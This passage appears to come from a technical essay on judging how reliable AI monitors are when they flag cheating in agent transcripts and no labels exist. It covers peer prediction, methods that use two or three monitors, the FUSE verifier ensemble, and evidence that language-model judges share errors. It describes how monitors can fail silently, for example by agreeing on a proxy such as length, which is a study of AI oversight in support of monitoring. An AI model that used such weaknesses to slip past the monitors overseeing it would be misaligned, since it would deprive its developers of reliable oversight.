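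A developer who knows the base rate can learn much more. At a base rate of 1%, the observed verdicts imply that J₁J₂ is 0.72. Neither J can exceed 0.95, because at this alarm rate a higher J would require a true positive rate above 100%. Since the product is 0.72, neither J can be below 0.76, which puts each true positive rate between 81% and 100%. With only one monitor, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% even if the developer knew the base rate.

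### Peer prediction

The idea of grading reports against each other comes from *peer prediction*, which scores a report by how well it predicts other people's reports on the same case. Economists and computer scientists developed it to pay people for honest reviews, grades and image labels that nobody could check. They worried mainly that people might answer carelessly or dishonestly, so they looked for scores that nobody could raise by misreporting what they saw.

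Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. Their scorer must know in advance how people's honest answers are related. Given one person's report, the scorer forecasts what a second person will report, then pays the first person for the forecast's accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, which pays the most on average when the forecast's probabilities are correct. If the second person is honest, an honest report produces the correct forecast, so misreporting cannot raise the expected payment.

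Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, analyse a version that subtracts the score of a forecast made without the report. With a logarithmic rule, the expected payment for honesty is the Shannon mutual information between the two reports. In the balanced example, a report of "cheating" raises the forecast chance that the other person also reports cheating from 50% to 82%. The payment is log₂(0.82/0.5) = 0.71 if the other person reports cheating and log₂(0.18/0.5) = −1.47 if not, which averages 0.32 for an honest report. Someone who reported the opposite of what they saw would average −1.08.

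But if both people always report "cheating", each earns 0.71 every time, more than twice the reward for honesty. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016), Jurca and Faltings showed that when two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their answers, any rule that makes honesty stable also makes some uninformative way of answering stable, and answering that way earns more.

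Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) asks people for their own answers and for predictions of others' answers. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so the scorer does not need to know how answers are related. Its original guarantees assume infinitely many participants.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

With many similar tasks, a scoring rule can penalise agreement that doesn't depend on the task. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, score two workers on whether they agree about the same task, then subtract how often their answers to different tasks would match. Two workers who both give the same answer to every task score zero, because their answers match as often on different tasks as on the same one.

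In the balanced example, honest workers earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 per task on average. (The paper's own formula would give 0.16, because its algebra drops a factor of 2.) Suppose one worker is honest and the other considers altering their reports. Every way of altering a yes-or-no report is a mixture of four rules:

| Reporting rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Report what you saw | 0.32 |
| Report the opposite | −0.32 |
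| Always report "cheating" | 0 |
| Always report "no cheating" | 0 |

The expected score of a mixture is the average of these scores, weighted by how often the worker uses each rule, so no mixture's expected score can exceed 0.32. This argument assumes that honest workers are right more than half the time.

With more than two possible answers, two people may gain by discarding information. Suppose two graders rate the same 100 transcripts for misconduct:

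| | Grader 2: none | Grader 2: minor | Grader 2: serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1: none** | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| **Grader 1: minor** | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| **Grader 1: serious** | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The two graders agree on 60 transcripts, compared with 38 expected by chance, so they score 0.22 when they report honestly. If both reported "minor" whenever they judged a transcript "serious", they would agree on 80, compared with 50 expected by chance, and their score would rise to 0.30.

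Shnayder and colleagues' *correlated agreement* rule fixes this by treating two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Here, "minor" and "serious" count as a match, so honest graders already earn 0.30.

No one can score higher than by reporting honestly, because an honest score includes every positive difference from chance and none of the negative ones. Changing reports can only add negative differences or leave out positive ones. A grader who ignores the transcript scores zero, because the differences in every row and column sum to zero. The scorer must know which pairs are positively correlated, but can estimate this from the reports if there are enough tasks.

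Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another's work on 104 questions. The exact-match rule guarantees that honest grading earns the highest expected score only if no two different grades occur together more often than chance. Neighbouring grades tended to occur together, so this condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

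The correlated agreement rule prevents graders from gaining by merging "minor" and "serious", but its weakness is that it does not reward them for keeping the two labels separate. In the example above, they earn 0.30 either way.

### Mutual information as the payment

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that the data processing inequality lies behind these results. They propose paying each person the mutual information between their report and someone else's. A person who alters a report, without seeing the other's, can use only what they observed and perhaps some random choices. This gives the chain

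other person's report → own observation → own report

so altering the report cannot raise its information about the other person's report. The same proof works for any measure that obeys the data processing inequality, including Shannon's and total-variation mutual information. It holds whether or not the other person is honest.

This guarantee concerns only the relation between reports, so it does not require conditional independence or even the existence of a true answer. A developer who wants to learn about cheating also needs conditional independence, to connect the shared information to the truth.

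Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge some "wishful thinking" in the proposal, because calculating the payment requires the exact probabilities of every pair of reports, while a scorer sees only a sample. Shannon's measure has no estimator that is right on average for every set of probabilities when the number of tasks is fixed. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solves this problem with a different measure, the size of the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two yes-or-no reports, it is

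|P(both yes) × P(both no) − P(only first yes) × P(only second yes)|

In the balanced example, this is 0.41² − 0.09² = 0.16. Under conditional independence, it equals p(1−p)|J₁J₂|, which is half the total-variation mutual information.

Altering a report multiplies the determinant by the probability of keeping a "yes" minus the probability of turning a "no" into a "yes". This factor lies between −1 and 1, so altering a report cannot increase the measure. For reports with more possible answers, the factor is the determinant of the table of alteration probabilities, which also lies between −1 and 1.

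Four tasks are enough for an unbiased estimate of the square of this measure. The scorer divides the tasks into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if the two people agree on "yes" for one task and "no" for the other, −1 if they disagree on both tasks in opposite ways, and 0 otherwise. A pair's expected score is twice the signed determinant, so the product of the two pairs' scores averages four times its square. If the people consistently disagree, both expected scores are negative and their product is still positive.

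Little improvement is possible on so few tasks. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) proves that no useful measure obeying the data processing inequality has an unbiased estimator with three tasks or fewer. With four or five yes-or-no tasks, the squared determinant is the only such measure with an unbiased estimator, apart from rescaling. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that reports with n possible answers require at least 2n tasks.

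The determinant is unsuitable for some monitors. If two conditionally independent monitors each give one of three severity ratings but the truth is yes or no, the determinant of their joint table is always zero, however accurate they are. The table is a mixture of two patterns, one for cheating transcripts and one for harmless ones, and a three-by-three table needs at least three patterns to have a nonzero determinant. To use the determinant, the developer would first have to reduce the ratings to yes or no. An exactly unbiased estimate also matters less to a developer with thousands of transcripts than to someone paying workers for a few tasks each.

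### What agreement leaves open

Even under conditional independence, very different pairs of monitors can produce the same verdict counts. In every row below, both monitors flag the same 41 of 100 transcripts, neither flags another 41, and each flags 9 that the other does not. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

| Base rate | M1: TPR, FPR | M2: TPR, FPR | I(T;M1), bits | I(T;M2), bits |
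|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1, 0 | 0.82, 0.18 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.82, 0.18 | 1, 0 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 39% | 1, 0.18 | 1, 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

If one monitor is perfect, the other provides exactly 0.32 bits, so the lower limit can't be raised without further assumptions. The developer also can't tell which monitor is better, because the measure of the information they share is symmetric. Kong proves that payments based on the determinant rank participants by quality if at least three of them are informative, but with only two, both receive the same payment.

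If the base rate is unknown, we can conclude even less from the running case. The verdicts are equally consistent with a base rate of 0.8%, where each monitor catches all cheating and flags 5% of harmless transcripts, and a base rate of 32%, where each monitor catches only 18% of cheating and raises no false alarms.

Agreement also does not show which verdict means "cheating". Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a scorer with no prior knowledge of how reports are related cannot reward honest reports strictly more than every consistent relabelling of them. Knowing roughly how common cheating is can help. In the running case, both monitors can be worse than chance only if at least 68% of transcripts contain cheating, so a developer who knows that cheating is rare can rule this out. In the balanced example, knowing that the base rate is 50% does not help, because that rate is consistent with either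 verdict meaning "cheating".

The shared information may also concern something other than cheating. Suppose both monitors respond to transcript length, and each misjudges the length of 10% of long transcripts and 10% of short ones, independently of the other. If half the transcripts are long, the monitors again agree on 82% and share 0.32 bits, but this shows only that they carry information about length. They are independent given length but not given cheating, so the lower limit no longer applies to cheating. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem among paid workers, who can agree closely without doing the task if they all copy their answers from language models.

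## Recovering error rates from several monitors

Adding a third monitor can let a developer work out error rates that two monitors leave undetermined. With two monitors, the developer sees four counts, one for each combination of verdicts. The counts add up to the number of transcripts, so only three of them are independent, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and each monitor's true and false positive rates. Three monitors give seven independent counts and seven unknowns. If the monitors are conditionally independent and each carries some information about cheating, the counts determine every error rate, apart from an ambiguity about which verdict means "cheating".

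### Three monitors when half the transcripts contain cheating

Suppose again that half the transcripts contain cheating and that each monitor has the same error rate e on cheating and harmless transcripts. Write the truth as +1 for cheating and −1 for harmless, and a verdict as +1 for a flag and −1 for no flag. A monitor's correlation with the truth is then the share of its verdicts that are right minus the share that are wrong:

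c = (1−e) − e = 1 − 2e

The developer can't observe c, but can observe how the monitors correlate with each other. Because T² is always 1, the product M1·M2 equals (M1·T)(M2·T). Each bracket is +1 when that monitor is right and −1 when it is wrong. Under conditional independence, the average of this product is the product of the brackets' averages, c₁ and c₂, so the correlation between the two monitors is c₁c₂.

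Suppose the correlation is 0.48 between M1 and M2, 0.32 between M1 and M3, and 0.24 between M2 and M3. Multiplying the two correlations that involve M1 and dividing by the third cancels c₂ and c₃:

c₁² = (c₁c₂)(c₁c₃)/(c₂c₃) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So c₁ is 0.8, c₂ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, and c₃ is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. M1's error rate is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 10%, so it provides 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits.

| Monitor | Correlation with the truth | Error rate | I(T;M), bits | Best lower limit from pairs, bits |
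|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| M2 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| M3 | 0.4 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The last column gives the most information the developer could certify for each monitor by comparing it with one other monitor. This limit is the same for M1 and M2, although M1 provides nearly twice as much information as M2.

The formula can work with a poor third monitor, but it becomes unreliable if that monitor is nearly useless. If c₃ were 0.05, the third monitor's correlations with M1 and M2 would be 0.04 and 0.03. With 10,000 transcripts, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.01, so chance could change them to 0.05 and 0.02. The formula would then give c₁² = 1.2, which is impossible.

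### Unequal base rates

Usually the developer doesn't know the base rate, and each monitor's error rate on cheating transcripts differs from its error rate on harmless ones. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) solves this case by also using the verdicts of three monitors at once.

For the derivation, it is easier to return to coding truth and verdicts as 1 or 0. Monitor i flags a transcript with probability fᵢ if it is harmless and fᵢ + Jᵢ if it contains cheating. If its alarm rate is rᵢ, then

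Mᵢ − rᵢ = Jᵢ(T − p) + noiseᵢ

where the noise averages zero for either value of T and is independent between monitors. Multiplying this expression for two monitors and averaging gives their covariance, which is the agreement formula from the previous section:

cᵢⱼ = p(1−p)JᵢJⱼ

Doing the same for three monitors gives their *third-order covariance*:

t = p(1−p)(1−2p)J₁J₂J₃

The factor 1−2p lets us find the base rate. The factor is positive when cheating is less common than not cheating, negative when cheating is more common, and zero when the two are equally common.

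The developer first calculates vᵢ = Jᵢ√(p(1−p)) for each monitor, in the same way as before:

v₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃)

Dividing t by v₁v₂v₃ then cancels all three values of J. The result, α, depends only on the base rate:

α = (1−2p)/√(p(1−p)), so p = ½(1 − α/√(4 + α²))

With p known, Jᵢ is vᵢ/√(p(1−p)), and the alarm rate gives the two rates that make up J:

aᵢ = rᵢ + (1−p)Jᵢ and fᵢ = rᵢ − pJᵢ

Suppose three monitors read 10,000 transcripts and produce the counts below. The developer sees the first four columns and can calculate the last column once the error rates are known.

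| M1 | M2 | M3 | Transcripts | Share that contain cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | flag | 888 | 97% |
| flag | flag | – | 792 | 73% |
| flag | – | flag | 152 | 63% |
| flag | – | – | 568 | 11% |
| – | flag | flag | 432 | 50% |
| – | flag | – | 2,088 | 7% |
| – | – | flag | 528 | 5% |
| – | – | – | 4,552 | 0.4% |

The alarm rates are 0.24, 0.42 and 0.20. M1 and M2 both flag 1,680 transcripts, so their covariance is 0.168 − 0.24 × 0.42 = 0.0672. The other two covariances are 0.056 for M1 and M3 and 0.048 for M2 and M3, and the third-order covariance is 0.02016. These give

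v₁ = √(0.0672 × 0.056 / 0.048) = 0.28

and, in the same way, v₂ = 0.24 and v₃ = 0.20. Then α = 0.02016/(0.28 × 0.24 × 0.20) = 1.5, and the base rate is ½(1 − 1.5/2.5) = 20%. Since √(0.2 × 0.8) is 0.4, J₁ is 0.28/0.4 = 0.7. M1's true positive rate is 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.10. The same steps give rates of 0.9 and 0.3 for M2 and 0.6 and 0.1 for M3. The three monitors provide 0.28, 0.18 and 0.15 bits.

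These counts match their expected values exactly, but real counts vary by chance, and this variation matters most when cheating is rare. Suppose three independent monitors, each with the error rates of the running case, read 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain cheating. Each estimated true positive rate then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 if someone had labelled those 100 transcripts. Reducing the standard error to 3 points without labels would take about 50,000 transcripts.

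### Using more than three monitors

Statisticians first studied this problem in medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated the errors observers make when compiling patient records, without knowing the patients' true answers. They used *expectation-maximisation* (EM) to look for the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable. EM starts with a guess at each patient's true answer, such as the majority answer. It estimates each observer's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

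With exactly three monitors, EM and the calculation above solve the same seven equations, so they give the same answer whenever that answer is a valid set of probabilities. With more monitors, there are more counts than unknowns, so the two methods can give different answers. EM may stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, so its result depends on the starting guess.

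*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) needs no starting guess. The covariance between any two different monitors is a product vᵢvⱼ, so the whole table of covariances depends on only one number per monitor. Those numbers are proportional to J, so they rank the monitors by balanced accuracy. Parisi and colleagues also use them as weights in a vote. Their method doesn't give the error rates themselves, and Jaffe and colleagues added a way to recover them.

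Jaffe and colleagues prove that the errors in their estimates shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. Their second method for finding the base rate tries many possible values and keeps the one that makes the full set of verdicts most probable. In simulations with ten independent classifiers, it was more accurate than the first method, which uses third-order covariances. However, it requires all the classifiers to be jointly independent, while the first method requires this only within each group of three.

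They also tried the method on 19,000 records, with ten classifiers each trained on 200 records to distinguish gamma rays from background. Using the estimated error rates to weight the classifiers' votes raised balanced accuracy by about 2% on average compared with Parisi and colleagues' weights, with an improvement in all 30 repeats.

If monitors give ratings such as "none", "minor" and "serious", the same method can treat each rating in turn as a yes-or-no question. This gives the probability that a monitor correctly identifies each level of severity, but not how often it mistakes one particular level for another. Estimating those rates requires methods that use the frequency of every combination of ratings from three monitors.

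### Why most monitors must beat chance

The counts in the table of 10,000 transcripts fit two sets of error rates equally well:

| | Base rate | M1: TPR, FPR | M2: TPR, FPR | M3: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors better than chance | 20% | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1 |
| Monitors worse than chance | 80% | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.6 |

The second row swaps the meanings of "cheating" and "harmless". In the formulas, this means taking the negative square root for every v. The covariances stay the same because each contains the product of two values of J, and both values change sign. The third-order covariance stays the same because 1−2p changes sign along with the product of the three values of J.

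Jaffe and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that more than half of the monitors are better than chance. In this example, it is enough to know whether any one monitor is better or worse than chance, because all three covariances are positive and so the monitors are either all better than chance or all worse. As with two monitors, knowing that cheating is uncommon would also rule out the second row.

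Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, stress that even after solving the problem exactly, someone outside the system must choose between the two solutions. Here, that person would need to read only a few of the 888 transcripts that all three monitors flag, since 97% of them contain cheating under the first solution and 3% under the second.

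Mutual information is the same under both solutions, so a developer can estimate how informative the monitors are without assuming that most of them do better than chance. The developer does need that assumption to act on a flag.

### Two monitors and two populations

A developer with only two monitors can use a second set of transcripts instead of a third monitor. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two medical tests by applying both to two populations with different rates of disease. The tests must be conditionally independent, and each must have the same error rates in both populations. Each population gives three independent counts, so the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two base rates and two error rates for each test.

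The alarm rates of test h in the two populations differ by

Eₕ = (p₂ − p₁)Jₕ

and the covariance of the tests in population g is pg(1−pg)J₁J₂. Dividing that covariance by E₁E₂ cancels both values of J and leaves

pg(1−pg)/(p₂−p₁)²

Each population gives one such equation, so together the equations determine the two base rates, and the error rates follow from those. As with three monitors, the equations also have a mirror-image solution in which both tests are worse than chance.

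Hui and Walter used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The results came from two populations, one from a school district and the other from a sanatorium.

| Positive result on | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux only | 4 | 31 |
| Tine only | 9 | 37 |
| Neither | 528 | 367 |

The method estimates that 2.7% of people in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium had tuberculosis. It also estimates that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Hui and Walter could check these miss rates against an earlier study of 362 patients who had taken both tests and whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria. In that study, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test 3.3%.

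This is better evidence than most for a method without labels, since it compares estimated error rates with measured ones. But the study of the 362 patients also supplied the sanatorium data, so the check isn't fully independent. Hui and Walter also suggest that it's reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests are much more alike.

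The method also needs a lot of data and a clear difference in base rates. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) warns that it can perform very poorly when the base rates are similar. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulates a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle and finds that, even when the base rates differ, it takes about 50,000 samples to estimate a true positive rate of 70% to within five percentage points.

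*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) recommends the method for machine-learning classifiers and allows the second dataset to be "contrived". For an AI monitor, that could mean transcripts from tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating. But contrived cheating may be easier to spot than real cheating, in which case the monitors' error rates would differ between the two datasets.

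Suppose 1% of ordinary transcripts and 20% of contrived ones contain cheating. Two independent monitors each flag 5% of harmless transcripts in both sets, but catch 90% of the contrived cheating and only 50% of the ordinary cheating. The formulas assume that each monitor has the same true positive rate in both sets. They give an estimate of 91% for that rate and 0.27% for the base rate in ordinary traffic. The developer would conclude that the monitors miss 9% of ordinary cheating when they miss half of it, and would underestimate how common it is by almost a factor of four.

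*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem. The error rates of a language model used as a judge can depend on the transcripts it reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. Using three monitors on a single set of transcripts avoids the assumption that error rates carry over, but it requires a stronger form of independence.

### How much depends on independence

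Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, examine a panel of language models that may share errors in any way at all. They prove that the panel's verdicts are then consistent with any base rate from 0% to 100%. This is because every combination of verdicts could be just as common on cheating transcripts as on harmless ones, with all the agreement between models due to something other than cheating. Adding monitors does not help. Assuming that cheating transcripts get at least as many flags as harmless ones does not help either, because the two could still get equally many.

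A more moderate failure of independence can also mislead the developer. In the balanced example, suppose M2 and M3 share some errors, which raises the correlation between them from 0.24 to 0.48. The formula then gives these error rates:

| Monitor | True error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10% | 22% |
| M2 | 20% | 8% |
| M3 | 30% | 22% |

M2 now appears to be the best monitor, although M1 actually is. The three correlations give no sign of this error, because three monitors provide just enough equations to solve for the unknowns, with none left over to check the result.

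Some weaker conclusions do not require independence. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, notes that two judges who disagree cannot both be completely right. In the table of 10,000 transcripts, M1 and M2 disagree on 32.4%, so at least one must be wrong on at least 16.2%. A developer who required an error rate below 15% from both monitors would know that at least one had failed, but not which. Monitors that make the same errors do not disagree, however, so low disagreement is no evidence that they work.

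### FUSE and its check on independence

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts Jaffe and colleagues' method to *verifiers*, which are language models and other scoring models that check answers. A verifier is a monitor that estimates whether an answer is correct. In the experiments, a model writes 50 or 100 answers to each question, several verifiers score every answer, and the aim is to choose a correct answer without any labels.

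The original method chose correct answers less often than a plain average of the verifiers' scores in 7 of 10 settings. Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain average in all 10. The method that Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues proposed in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) also did worse in all 10, although it allows for groups of classifiers that share errors. Lee and colleagues attribute the original method's failure to its independence assumptions. They find substantial correlations between many of the verifiers even when looking only at correct answers or only at wrong ones.

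FUSE (Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling) therefore begins by measuring how badly the verifiers violate independence. If any three verifiers are conditionally independent, dividing their third-order covariance by the covariance of the first two gives

t₁₂₃/c₁₂ = (1−2p)J₃

The ratio depends on the third verifier but not on the other two. In the table of 10,000 transcripts, the ratio for M3 is 0.02016/0.0672 = 0.30. If the developer added a fourth independent monitor, pairing it with M1 or M2 should also give 0.30 for M3. For each verifier, FUSE calculates the ratio with different pairs and takes the variance, then adds up these variances. In a large sample, a total well above zero shows that the verifiers are not independent in threes. The check needs at least four verifiers, because with three, each verifier can be matched with only one pair.

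A total near zero is weaker evidence. Verifiers that detected only length, like the two monitors in the earlier example, would still pass the check. The check also misses shared errors when half the answers are correct and the verifiers treat correct and wrong answers symmetrically, because all third-order covariances are then zero, however strongly the errors depend on each other.

FUSE next tries to reduce the violation. Many verifiers give a score, and the threshold that turns that score into a verdict affects how the verdicts depend on each other. FUSE adjusts one verifier's threshold at a time, looking for the combination with the lowest total variance. It then applies Jaffe and colleagues' formulas to the resulting verdicts and drops any verifier whose estimated balanced accuracy is below one half.

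FUSE uses the estimated error rates and the verdicts of three verifiers to compute the probability that each answer is correct. It averages this probability over every group of three verifiers, which avoids assuming that all the verifiers are jointly independent. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for combining scores into a probability, to these averages and chooses the answer with the highest predicted probability.

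### An error in the printed formula

Lee and colleagues' paper appears to misprint one of the formulas that FUSE relies on. Jaffe and colleagues code truth and verdicts as ±1 and write b for the share of positive cases minus the share of negative ones, μ for a monitor's average verdict and v for J√(1−b²). Their formulas for the true positive rate (*sensitivity*) and the true negative rate (*specificity*) are

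sensitivity = ½(1 + μ + v√((1−b)/(1+b)))

specificity = ½(1 − μ + v√((1+b)/(1−b)))

The two square roots are inverses of each other, but Lee and colleagues print the first one in both formulas. We can check the formulas on M1 in the table of 10,000 transcripts, where b = −0.6, μ = −0.52 and v = 0.56. Jaffe and colleagues' formulas give the correct sensitivity of ½(0.48 + 0.56 × 2) = 0.80 and the correct specificity of ½(1.52 + 0.56 × 0.5) = 0.90. Using the first square root in both formulas would give a specificity of ½(1.52 + 0.56 × 2) = 1.32, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

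The paper also misprints the weights that Jaffe and colleagues use to combine verdicts. The printed formula would give no weight to a verifier with equal sensitivity and specificity, however accurate it was. These errors may be only in the text. If they were also in the code, the comparison in which the original method did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings would be unfair to that method.

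### Results on choosing answers

The ten settings come from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each answering five sets of questions. FUSE beat the plain average in all ten, by between 0.4 and 8.7 percentage points. It also matched Weaver, an earlier method that uses labels for 5% of the questions; each method did better in five settings. The table shows some of these results and two further tests. In one, Gemini 3 Pro answered 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. In the other, a smaller Qwen model answered 123 modified problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

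| Questions | Answer chosen at random | Plain average | FUSE | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 8B model | 28.3% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 47.1% |
| GPQA, 70B model | 42.9% | 60.1% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| MATH500, 8B model | 49.9% | 75.2% | 83.9% | 74.8% |
| MATH500, 70B model | 78.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 51.2% |
| IMO shortlist | 53.3% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 62.1% |

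On Humanity's Last Exam, the plain average was slightly worse than choosing at random, and FUSE was only 2.2 points better than random, about 14 of 649 questions. On the IMO problems, the nine verifiers were nearly independent and about equally accurate, so weighting them equally was already close to the best choice and FUSE could only match the plain average.

### Choosing answers and estimating error rates

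These results show that FUSE is useful for choosing answers, but not that its estimated error rates are accurate. The choice depends only on which answer scores highest. For example, if votes are weighted by J, halving every monitor's J would not change any choice. But a developer who wanted to assess a monitor would be badly misled by an estimated J of 0.35 if the true value were 0.7.

The estimates also describe each verifier at the threshold that FUSE chose to reduce dependence. A monitor run at a different threshold would have different error rates. When FUSE handles questions one at a time, it estimates the error rates from only 50 or 100 answers per question. If 25 of 50 answers are correct, an estimated true positive rate of 0.8 would have a standard error of 8 percentage points even with labels.

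Hui and Walter checked their estimates against confirmed tuberculosis cases, but Lee and colleagues publish no comparison between estimated and true error rates. They could make one from their existing data, because they needed to know which answers were correct to calculate the percentages in the table.

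## Detecting and allowing for shared errors

The methods for two or more monitors assume conditional independence and can fail badly without it. Suppose two monitors each flag exactly the longer half of the transcripts, and length is unrelated to cheating. Their outputs share a full bit of information, so a developer who trusted the limit I(M1;M2) ≤ I(T;M1) would conclude that both monitors were perfect, even though neither provides any information about cheating.

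### A lower limit that allows for shared errors

We can correct the limit by splitting the information that T and M2 jointly hold about M1 in two ways:

I(T;M1) + I(M1;M2|T) = I(M1;M2) + I(T;M1|M2)

The last term cannot be negative, so

I(T;M1) ≥ I(M1;M2) − I(M1;M2|T)

The subtracted term is the information the two verdicts share among transcripts with the same true label. It is zero when the verdicts are conditionally independent, which leaves the earlier limit unchanged. For the two length monitors it is 1 bit, so the corrected limit is zero.

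The developer cannot calculate the subtracted term from verdicts alone, because the calculation requires sorting the transcripts by T. In the balanced example, two monitors agreed on 82% of transcripts and shared 0.32 bits. Each row below describes a case that produces exactly those verdicts, with each monitor equally likely to err on cheating and harmless transcripts.

| Error rate of each monitor | Transcripts both get wrong | Correlation between errors | Subtracted term, bits | Corrected limit, bits | I(T;M1), bits |
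|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 21% | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 41% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

At error rates of 20% and above, the monitors provide less than 0.32 bits, so the uncorrected limit is false. To use the corrected limit, the developer has to assume a maximum for the subtracted term. If the developer assumes that the term is at most 0.12 bits, for example, they can certify 0.20 bits. They could get the maximum from labelled test cases, provided that errors overlap as much on those cases as in real traffic.

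### A shared reference in electron microscopy

Electron microscopists encountered this problem when they split their images into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the averages. Before averaging thousands of noisy images of a molecule, they shift each one to the position where it best matches a reference image. *Resolution measurement in structures derived from single particles* shows that the two averages then correlate even if the images contain only noise. Each image ends up where its noise happens to look most like the reference, so it adds a faint trace of the reference to its half's average, and both averages contain that trace.

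For images of 64 by 64 pixels, the correlation between the halves is 0.67 with 1,000 images and 0.91 with 5,000. There is no signal here, although a correlation of 0.91 would normally indicate a strong one. Collecting more images makes the problem worse, because averaging removes the independent noise and leaves the trace.

Weak signals cause a similar error. In one simulation, 10,000 images contained a real pattern whose variance was 1/25 that of the noise. At one fine level of detail, the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.82, but the final average matched the real pattern no better than noise would.

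The remedy is to align each half to its own reference, made only from the images in that half. In a simulation with a stronger signal, the correlation between the two separately aligned halves gave a good estimate of how well the average matched the real pattern, except where the signal was weakest.

For monitors, a shared reference could be a transcript summary that both read, worked examples in both sets of instructions, or labels used to train both. It could also be the developer, if they revise the instructions until the monitors agree. Independent processing would mean giving each monitor the raw transcript, having different people write the two sets of instructions, and never showing one monitor the other's verdict.

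This may not be enough for language models. Each image has its own noise, so aligning the halves separately keeps them independent. But language models acquire many of their errors in training, before a developer writes any instructions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures as reasons models from different companies make the same mistakes.

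### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions and 349 models on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten choices. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the four-choice questions and 42% of the time on the others. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

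Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. When verdicts are yes or no, two wrong verdicts always match, so the useful measure for monitors is how often they are wrong about the same transcript.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven model families. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts an average correlation φ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

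k / (1 + (k−1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

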